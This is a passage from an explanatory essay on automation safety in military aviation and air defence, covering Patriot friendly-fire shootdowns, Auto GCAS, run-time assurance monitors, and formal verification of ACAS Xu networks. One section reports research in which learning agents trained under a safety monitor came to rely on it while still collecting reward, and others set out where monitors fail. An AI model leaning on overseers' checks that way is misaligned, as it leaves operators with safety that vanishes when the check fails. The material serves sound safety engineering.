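An IFF reply would still have prevented the engagement, but the Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted query, known as Mode 4. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure in the aircraft's IFF equipment. Some power failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen could not know that they needed to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as another factor, although Mode 1 would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole IFF set.

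Neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment replies to an IFF query, but Patriot's rules treated silence as one sign of a hostile missile. A fault in the Tornado's IFF equipment therefore made the battery more likely to fire, whereas a railway signal is designed to stop trains if its cable breaks.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with a wider picture of the airspace. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found more generally that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", because batteries, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably share and match their tracks.

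The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have used up part of that minute if the target had been a real missile.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its officials blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF failure. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and that the rules of engagement had been too weak to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF. The British explanation is more convincing, because equipment failures are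 normal in war and a battery has to cope with them.

### The F/A-18: an order that fired a missile

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the crews to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found an F/A-18 instead.

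The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had written in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported.

Standby was a sensible default, since the launchers would not fire if nobody did anything. But the order that lifted it, to make the launchers ready, could mean either preparing to fire or firing, whereas a nuclear weapon's unique signal serves only to arm it. The safeguard therefore worked only if the officer remembered which mode the batteries were in.

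Official and later accounts differ on what the crews were shooting at. Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley describes a false track caused by electromagnetic interference and an aircraft that happened to be in the wrong place. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) adds that Patriot radars close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. In an article held by the AI Incident Database, a reporter embedded with a battery described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real. If the track was false, better IFF alone might not have saved White.

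An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and relied on hindsight. The Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991 and taught them to trust the system. A general asked Hawley how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

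### Many friendly aircraft, few missiles

The Defense Science Board also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation didn't suit the conditions. It suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate can mean that a large share of alarms are false.

Suppose that the system detects all nine missiles and misclassifies a friendly sortie as a missile with probability q. The expected number of false alarms is 41,000 × q, and the share of alarms that are real is about

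9 / (9 + 41,000q)

| Illustrative error rate per sortie | Expected false alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the computer classifies 99.99 per cent of friendly sorties correctly, but nearly a third of its alarms are false. If the error rate were ten times higher, a crew that trusted every alarm would usually be firing at friendly aircraft. Trusting the alarms looks much more reasonable if the error rate is ten times lower, or if the attack is heavy. With 100 missiles, 1,000 friendly sorties and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be false.

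The real error rate is unknown. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000, but that figure leaves out any false alarms that did not lead to a launch. Sorties are also a crude measure, because several batteries could observe the same aircraft several times during one sortie. The Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even an error rate of 1 in a million per observation could produce several false alarms.

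Published counts of the friendly-fire incidents differ too. Hawley says that two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, because he includes one in which a US F-16 attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.

### The price of holding fire

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, required batteries to get permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Hawley writes that the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat.

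Patriots had engaged all nine missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Under the new rule, there might have been no defence against a tenth missile. None came, so the restriction led to no deaths, but the Air Force could not have known that when it imposed the rule. The Scud at Dhahran killed 28 people, while the two shootdowns in 2003 killed three. At 1.5 deaths per aircraft, one miss as bad as Dhahran would kill as many people as about 19 shootdowns. Dhahran is close to a worst case, because few missiles hit a full barracks.

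Holding fire is sometimes harmless. Central Command told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that Patriots had not fired at six other Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were going to land.

Other remedies could protect aircraft without leaving the ground undefended. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, improve the links between air-defence systems and create safe corridors for returning aircraft. The RAF's commander-in-chief called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. In the expected-loss formula, these measures are meant to reduce false engagements without increasing misses.

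The Board also recommended giving operators more control. This helps only if they have the time and skill to use it, and Hawley warns that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed in a mass attack. The Army later added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened training, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned.

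### The dispute over the main cause

Researchers disagree about why accidents like these happen. According to normal accidents theory, associated with Charles Perrow, they are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little time to correct a fault. A rival school studies "high-reliability organisations", such as the crews of nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which have managed dangerous equipment safely through experience, a strong safety culture and readiness to learn from mistakes. On this view, better-trained Patriot crews in a better-run organisation could have avoided the losses.

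Ding argues that both theories start too late, after a system is in service. He blames the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which contractors complete the requirements, design, construction and testing in order. Soldiers then try the product when it is too late to change the basic design.

Ding's strongest evidence is that people already knew about several of Patriot's faults. Operational tests had shown that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training. Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Complexity alone cannot explain why an organisation leaves a known fault in place. Ding accepts, however, that the ghost tracks fit normal accidents theory better.

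He also claims that a better Army culture could not have prevented Dhahran. This seems wrong, because the Army's project office had the Israeli data, and a clear instruction to restart every eight hours would probably have kept the Scud inside the range gate.

Ding finds a similar pattern in two accidents at sea. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Official investigations blamed human error, but Ding points to the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. An engineer with combat experience had argued for including that rate during development. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker after its crew became confused about which station controlled the steering,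 and ten sailors died. The Navy had not consulted its human-factors experts when it modernised the controls.

As a contrast, Ding describes flight-planning software that an Air Force unit called Kessel Run developed with constant user feedback. When the software had problems during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the unit made several fixes within 12 hours. But this is one success over 17 days, in software that does not fire weapons. The waterfall method does not always lead to failure, since it also produced the Patriot software that engaged all nine missiles in 2003.

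The acquisition process best explains why known faults reached the battlefield, but not why a battery went into action without its communications equipment or why a British aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed. The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes, which is a good reason not to attribute every accident to the same cause.

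### Written rules and learned ones

Patriot used rules written by engineers, which made its errors easier to investigate. GAO staff examined the program that caused the clock error and repeated the calculations to check the Army's correction. The RAF board could identify the criteria the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that this kind of tracing has made testing reasonably effective for conventional software. If a learned classifier had misidentified the Tornado, engineers would probably have had to retrain it and then check that it had not become worse at something else.

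Learned components also bring new ways to fail. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) examines how poor training data in decision aids for air and missile defence could contribute both to letting a hostile attack through and to attacking something harmless. It also considers the danger that crews would distrust the aid, the opposite of the problem in 2003.

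Many of the other lessons apply to both rule-based and learned software. Dhahran was a case of distribution shift in a rule-based system, because Patriot faced faster targets and ran for longer than its designers had planned. A learned classifier would also get no reply from a broken IFF set, and its crew would still have about a minute to decide.

The base-rate problem would also remain unless the new classifier made fewer errors. By the arithmetic used for the 32 nuclear accidents, 41,000 independent friendly sorties without an error would show only that its error rate was below about 1 in 13,700. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 error-free sorties.

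## Fighter aircraft whose computers can override the pilot or the neural network

A Patriot battery under attack has no safe state, because holding fire can kill people just as firing can. But a fighter diving towards the ground can reach one by rolling upright and climbing. Timing a computer's takeover is hard because the aircraft still crashes if the computer acts too late, while acting too early ruins what the pilot was trying to do.

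Since late 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that can override the pilot. Auto GCAS has no learned component, but it is relevant to military AI because it supervises a controller that nobody can verify, the human pilot, and engineers want to supervise neural networks in the same way.

### How Auto GCAS decides to act

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how his F-16 then fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him over the radio three times to recover. At about the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over, and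 the aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself, according to *Auto GCAS*, an account by the system's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

Controlled flight into terrain is an accident in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

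Auto GCAS uses precise navigation data, aircraft performance data and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the system.

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions" (Hobbs and Li, 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*). Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but there are good reasons to rank it last.

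A malfunction can occur on any flight, but the system helps only on the rare flight that would otherwise end in a crash. By 2023 it had saved 12 aircraft in about nine years, or 1.3 a year. Suppose that 600 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year. If the system caused one crash per 100,000 flight hours, it would destroy about 1.2 aircraft a year and cancel nearly all of its benefit.

The other reason is that pilots can switch the system off. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which a pilot said that a single mistake by the system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. A more cautious version might prevent 99 per cent when switched on, but only about 89 per cent overall if it annoyed pilots into flying with it off one time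 in ten.

### What half a second costs

The height an aircraft needs to recover depends on how fast it is sinking and how hard it can pull. In a simplified model, the aircraft sinks at speed v, waits for T seconds and then accelerates upwards at a constant rate a. The height it loses before it stops sinking is

H = v²/(2a) + vT

The wings must provide 1 g of lift to support the aircraft's weight, so a 5 g pull leaves about 4 g of net upward acceleration, or 39 metres per second squared. An aircraft sinking at 200 metres per second then needs about 5 seconds and 510 metres to stop descending. Each second of delay adds another 200 metres.

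| Sink rate (m/s) | Time to stop sinking (s) | Height lost with no delay (m) | Height lost with a one-second delay (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 127 | 227 |
| 200 | 5.1 | 510 | 710 |
| 300 | 7.6 | 1,147 | 1,447 |

Doubling the sink rate quadruples the height lost during the pull. The student's aircraft in 2016 sank at more than 270 metres per second on average, so by the same formula it would have needed over 900 metres to pull out. A real recovery is more complicated, because the aircraft may have to roll first and the lift from its wings does not point straight up in a steep dive.

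Designers need some margin for errors in the height measurement, gusts of wind and the time taken to roll. At 200 metres per second, every half-second of margin takes away another 100 metres of height that the pilot could otherwise use. With a one-second margin, Auto GCAS would interrupt any dive at that speed 710 metres above the ground, even if the pilot was about to pull out at 650 metres.

The trade between false and missed engagements also applies to Auto GCAS. A false alarm is an automatic pull-up, or fly-up, that the pilot did not need, and a miss is a fly-up that starts too late. The system largely avoids this conflict because pilots normally pull up before the last possible moment. According to Hobbs and Li, it acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. If pilots always start to recover with at least 1.5 seconds in hand and the computer needs only 1 second, designers can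 set the trigger anywhere in the half second between them without causing either kind of error.

That window shrinks when pilots fly more aggressively. Hobbs and Li therefore recommend adjustable parameters, because a fly-up that is a nuisance on one mission may be reasonable on another. A smaller margin for a low-level attack increases the risk of a crash but improves the chance of completing the mission.

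### The record in service

Before the system entered service, testers made 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which supplies the US Air Force's fighter units. By the arithmetic used for the 32 nuclear accidents, this puts the failure rate below about 1 in 560, if the tests were representative of real emergencies. That is very good for a system that acts only when a crash is otherwise almost certain. But the count does not measure how often the system would intervene when it should not, which would take many hours of ordinary flying to find out.

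Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company's Israeli chief executive gave the same totals as minimums in December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, but Hobbs and Li had already reported those numbers in 2023. The totals are probably out of date, because three years without another save would be unlikely at the earlier rate of 1.3 aircraft saved a year.

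Nobody can be sure that every one of these aircraft would have crashed. The student in 2016, for example, was waking up during the recovery, although at that speed he had very little time left. Lockheed Martin gives no figure for unwanted fly-ups, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the system meets its second requirement, not to interfere.

Auto GCAS did not prevent the loss of an F-16 in South Korea in May 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), a partial electrical failure began 11 seconds after take-off. Within 30 seconds the aircraft had lost Auto GCAS, radio contact and its inertial navigation system, which measures heading and attitude. The pilot was in cloud, and his main and backup displays showed the horizon in different positions. He ejected at 710 feet, less than three minutes after take-off, and survived. The crash destroyed the aircraft, which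 was worth about $29 million.

The accident was a common-mode failure. The electrical fault disabled the automatic protection and also deprived the pilot of reliable instruments in cloud, when he most needed that protection. The investigators found that the failed systems had displayed no warning messages, so the pilot had no direct indication that he had lost the protection.

Switching Auto GCAS off may still be the right response to bad data. Without reliable data on the aircraft's orientation, the system could roll a healthy aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The requirement to do no harm therefore favours leaving control with the pilot when the navigation fails, even if the pilot can't see.

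Fitting the system to older aircraft has also been slow. Auto GCAS needs digital flight controls, but Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue ones. Taiwan sought the system after a fatal crash in 2018 but had not installed it when another F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). The defence minister then promised to begin installation by the end of 2026 and finish in 2027. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the January crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS relies on the mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

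Lockheed Martin planned to begin fitting Auto GCAS to F-35s in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### A monitor for any controller

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a monitor can override a complex controller. The controller may be a person or a neural network. Hobbs and Li call it a black box because engineers can see only its inputs and outputs. They describe the monitor as a white box, since engineers fully understand how it works.

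The best-known version of run-time assurance is the Simplex pattern, which Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, credit to a 2001 paper by Sha. It works as follows:

1. A complex controller flies the aircraft and pursues the mission.
2. A monitor checks how close the aircraft is to the edge of its safe range.
3. Near the edge, a switch hands control to a simpler fallback controller, which engineers have verified in advance.

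In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the complex controller, and the roll and 5 g pull are the fallback. A designer could replace the pilot with a neural network and leave the rest unchanged.

To guarantee safety, the monitor has to switch before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between the constraint set, which contains every condition that breaks no safety rule at that moment, and the safe set, which contains only the conditions from which the controller can keep obeying the rules for ever. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brake can stop it in time. An aircraft 400 metres up and sinking at 200 metres per second is likewise still flying, but with a 4 g net pull it cannot avoid the ground.

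The safe set depends on the fallback. A fallback that could manage only 2 g of net acceleration would need 1,020 metres to recover from the same dive instead of 510, so the monitor would have to interrupt the pilot at a much higher altitude. A better fallback gives the complex controller more room. An uncrewed aircraft strong enough for a 9 g pull would need only about 255 metres, with no risk of a pilot on board losing consciousness.

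Run-time assurance also lets engineers verify the complex component less rigorously. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain that a network working alone would have to meet the entire safety requirement, but that there is no widely accepted way to determine how often it will fail dangerously. Civil aviation grades the rigour of software development from A, the strictest, to E. If designers add a separate monitor, they can develop it to level A and the complex component to a lower level, such as C.

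In another common design, the complex component detects its own failure and triggers a backup. Fenn and colleagues think this is harder with machine learning than with traditional software. A classifier that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer will not trigger its backup. The monitor in the Simplex pattern does not rely on the network to detect its own errors.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor does not become harder to verify as the complex controller grows, and that engineers need not verify it again each time they change the controller. They write that run-time assurance lets designers "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". This is true of development, since one team can pursue performance while another proves safety. In flight the trade-off remains, because a larger safety margin leaves the complex controller less space in which to manoeuvre.

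They also say that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system, but not be the only reason to trust it when the complex controller is unreliable. If a bad network drives the aircraft to the edge of its safe set every few seconds, the monitor may prevent a crash each time, but the aircraft will get little of its mission done. More interventions also mean more chances for a fault in the monitor or the fallback to cause an accident.

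### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the complex controller completely, whereas a safety filter changes the controller's command only as much as safety requires. If a neural network commands a gentle pull when the aircraft needs a slightly harder one, the filter increases the pull and leaves the network in control.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the state of the aircraft, such as its height and speed. Designers choose h so that the safe set contains exactly the states where

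h(x) ≥ 0

The value of h is then a measure of the remaining safety margin. It is zero at the edge of the safe set. To keep the aircraft inside, the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition therefore allows the margin to shrink quickly far from the edge, only slowly closer in, and not at all at the edge, so the aircraft cannot cross it.

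The filter picks the command closest to the one requested, among those that the aircraft can carry out and that meet this condition. A requested command that already meets the condition passes through unchanged.

The diving aircraft gives a simple example. If z is its height above flat ground, its safety margin is the height left over after a full recovery:

h = z − v²/(2a)

Let u be the upward acceleration that the filter allows, up to a maximum of a. Differentiating h gives dh/dt = −v(1 − u/a). If the designer chooses α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

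u ≥ a(1 − kh/v)

A full pull, u = a, makes dh/dt zero, so the aircraft can always meet the condition. This is what makes the guarantee work, as long as the model is right. With a sink rate of 200 metres per second, a maximum net acceleration of 4 g and k equal to 1 per second, the two kinds of monitor behave as follows:

| Height (m) | Margin h (m) | Least net upward acceleration under the filter | Action of a Simplex switch with no added margin |
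|---|---|---|---|
| 710 | 200 | 0 g | none |
| 610 | 100 | 2 g | none |
| 560 | 50 | 3 g | none |
| 510 | 0 | 4 g | full 4 g recovery |

At 610 metres, the filter leaves a 3 g command unchanged but raises a 1 g command to 2 g. It intervenes earlier than the switch but more gently. Setting k to 0.5 would make it gentler still, but it would begin to restrict the dive at 910 metres.

Auto GCAS acts late and with full force, which suits a human pilot who resents small corrections and can turn the system off. Earlier and smoother corrections may suit a neural network better, since it would not turn them off out of annoyance. However, early corrections can lose a dogfight if they prevent a tight but survivable turn.

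### Learned agents in the air and in training

In 2022, learned agents began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 operated by the US Air Force, under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agents are programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try many actions in simulation and receive a numerical reward for good results. In 2023, they flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

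Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could take control. Engineers changed the aircraft's software between flights. Such changes are much easier to approve quickly if the safeguards are separate from the part that changes, which is one of the main arguments for run-time assurance.

DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights in 2024 and said that the safety pilots had not needed to switch the agents off, but did not say which side had won. The announcement therefore showed that learned agents could fly a real fighter close to another aircraft under supervision, but not how well they fought. There were also too few flights to show that the agents could fly safely without a safety pilot. An uncrewed combat aircraft has no safety pilot on board, so its software has to detect danger and recover from it.

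Designers also have to decide whether the monitor should be on while an agent is training. Leaving it on prevents crashes, which is essential if the agent trains on real hardware, but it can hide the agent's mistakes. For example, the fastest route to a good firing position might pass too close to the ground. If the monitor pulls the aircraft up each time and the agent still collects its reward, the agent has no incentive to learn a safer route and may come to rely on the monitor.

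Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs examined this in an ablation study, which removes one part of a method at a time to see what difference it makes. They trained agents with and without a run-time assurance monitor on simulated tasks, including balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft, and then tested them without it. Some of the agents trained with the monitor had come to depend on it. These tasks are much simpler than air combat, so the result shows that dependence can happen but doesn't establish how common it would be in a fighter.

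One remedy is to deduct some reward whenever the monitor intervenes, so that the agent learns to avoid needing it. Too small a penalty may leave the agent relying on the monitor, while too large a penalty may keep it so far from the limits that it wastes much of the aircraft's performance. Testing the agent in simulation with the monitor off shows how much of its safe behaviour depends on the monitor. This test is useful even if designers never plan to fly without the monitor, because the electrical failure in South Korea shows that a monitor can stop working in flight.

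### Where a monitor stops working

Safety proofs for a monitor rely on a model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. For example, if a damaged wing cut the available net acceleration from 4 g to 3 g but the monitor still assumed 4 g, it would begin recovery from a 200-metre-per-second dive at 510 metres. The damaged aircraft would need 680 metres, so it would hit the ground while descending at 100 metres per second. Designers can allow for such differences by assuming a less capable aircraft, but the larger margin would restrict every undamaged one.

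The monitor also needs accurate information. Auto GCAS relies on navigation data and a stored map, which could be missing a mast built after the map was made. A second F-16 crashed in South Korea in December 2023 after its satellite and inertial navigation system failed in bad weather, according to the Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. A monitor that used the same navigation data would have had no reliable basis for a recovery. Independent sensors reduce this danger, but they add weight and cost, and designers must decide what the monitor should do when the sensors disagree.

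The fallback must also be safe. Pulling up usually is, but an aircraft whose engine has failed cannot keep climbing, and one that avoids the ground may fly into another aircraft. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a companion system for avoiding mid-air collisions and combined it with Auto GCAS. Designers of the combined system need to find a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, but there may not be one in a crowded sky near a mountainside.

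Fenn and colleagues note that some monitors disconnect a faulty component, which assumes that losing its function is less harmful than receiving a wrong output. That assumption is reasonable for an optional aid, but not for the only controller of an aircraft in flight or an air-defence battery like the one at Dhahran. Uncrewed aircraft that lose radio contact raise a similar problem, because flying home is not always safe or useful.

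Finally, designers must be able to state the safety limit in terms the monitor can measure. "Do not hit the ground" meets this requirement because an aircraft can measure its height and speed, its computer holds a map, and physics determines how much room it needs to avoid the ground. Hobbs and colleagues give another example, a rule that two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, which can be written as a short formula involving their positions.

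"Do not hit a civilian" is a much harder requirement. No instrument measures whether a person is a civilian, and the answer can depend on what that person is doing. A camera provides only an array of pixels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers express safety requirements in terms of objects and the relations between them, so some component must first turn the pixels into objects. That component is usually a neural network, and its errors carry over into everything that relies on it.

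Suppose a monitor blocks every shot at anyone a classifier labels a civilian. Even if engineers prove that the blocking mechanism never fails, the proof covers only people who receive that label. If the classifier misses 5 per cent of civilians, the monitor will still allow shots at about five of every 100 civilians the weapon targets. Researchers have proved some properties of small collision-avoidance networks, but those networks take in numbers such as distance and speed, not pictures of a street.

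Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report their uncertainty and to output "unknown" in conditions they were not built for. They would place a learned controller under a Simplex-style monitor with a verified fallback. Their paper is a research agenda, and it lists writing specifications among the unsolved problems.

Armed forces can replace the rule about civilians with one that a monitor can enforce, such as a ban on releasing weapons within 500 metres of a hospital's coordinates. If the aircraft knows its own position, engineers could verify this rule almost as thoroughly as a minimum-altitude rule. It would protect people near listed hospitals, but not civilians who had fled to an unlisted building elsewhere.

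## Collision avoidance by neural network: what could be proved

A run-time monitor can keep an aircraft safe even if nobody understands the neural network that flies it. The alternative is to prove that the network itself behaves correctly. Researchers have often tried this on a set of small networks built as an early research prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

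### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer design. Its developers compute the best advice in advance by weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, looks up this advice in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 GB, which is worryingly large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

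The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The researchers used nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores five possible outputs: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

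Between the inputs and outputs are 300 hidden units in six layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the values in the layer before it, then applies a function called a ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A network of this shape has 13,305 fitted numbers. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks need about 2.4 MB.

The smaller network's advice is harder to check than the table's, because the table has a finite number of entries and the network also accepts every value between them. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that no such test could rule out a fault between the tested points.

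### Turning a requirement into a calculation

Formal verification can cover all the points in between. For a ReLU network, it works as follows:

1. Engineers state the requirement in numbers. "Do not report clear of conflict when an intruder is close and directly ahead" becomes a range for each input, plus the condition that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.
2. A program searches for an input within those ranges that breaks the condition.
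3. The program treats each hidden unit as two cases. If z is positive, the unit outputs z, and otherwise it outputs 0. Once the case for every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can determine whether any input breaks the condition.
4. If the program finds such an input, it returns it as a counterexample. If it rules out every case, it has proved the requirement for every input in the ranges.

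Verification is difficult because a network with 300 hidden units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Useful programs have to rule out most combinations without examining them individually.

A network with two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that x is the intruder's distance to the side of the aircraft's path, in miles, with negative values on the left. The network computes

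h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Here y is the score for turning, so a low value favours a turn. The requirement is that y is at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1.

| First unit | Second unit | Possible values of x | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outputs x | outputs 0 | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| outputs 0 | outputs −x | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| outputs x | outputs −x | only 0 | 0 | 0 |
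| outputs 0 | outputs 0 | only 0 | 0 | 0 |

No case exceeds 1.5, so the requirement holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the search would have found a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

Current tools avoid listing all the cases by using bound propagation, which calculates a range for each unit and passes it forward. In this example, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too loose to prove the requirement because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1. The tool then splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is positive, h₂ is 0, and if x is negative, h₁ is 0, so y is at most 1 in both cases. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch-and-bound.

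Tighter bounds make some splits unnecessary. Over this range, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, which proves the requirement in one step. In a large network the bounds become looser with each layer, so tools still have to split many units.

### The first proofs for ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. It let a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repaired the mismatch. It split a unit into two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

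They checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one.

| Property | What it requires | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A low "clear of conflict" score if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 and 4 | No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead | 42 each | all proved | 11 |
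| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | Consistent advice in a given region | 1 each | all proved | 89 |
| 7 | No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after earlier "weak left" advice, if vertical separation is large | 1 | violated | 11 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 checks in about ten days of computing. The first property it checked concerns needless alerts, and the third and fourth concern missed ones.

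The two violations had different explanations. For property 8, the counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so a network could continue to recommend a turn when the intruder was far away. The verification had correctly found a violation, but property 2 was stricter than the developers needed.

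The team also tested whether small changes in the inputs could alter the advice. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advice for every x′ that satisfies

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

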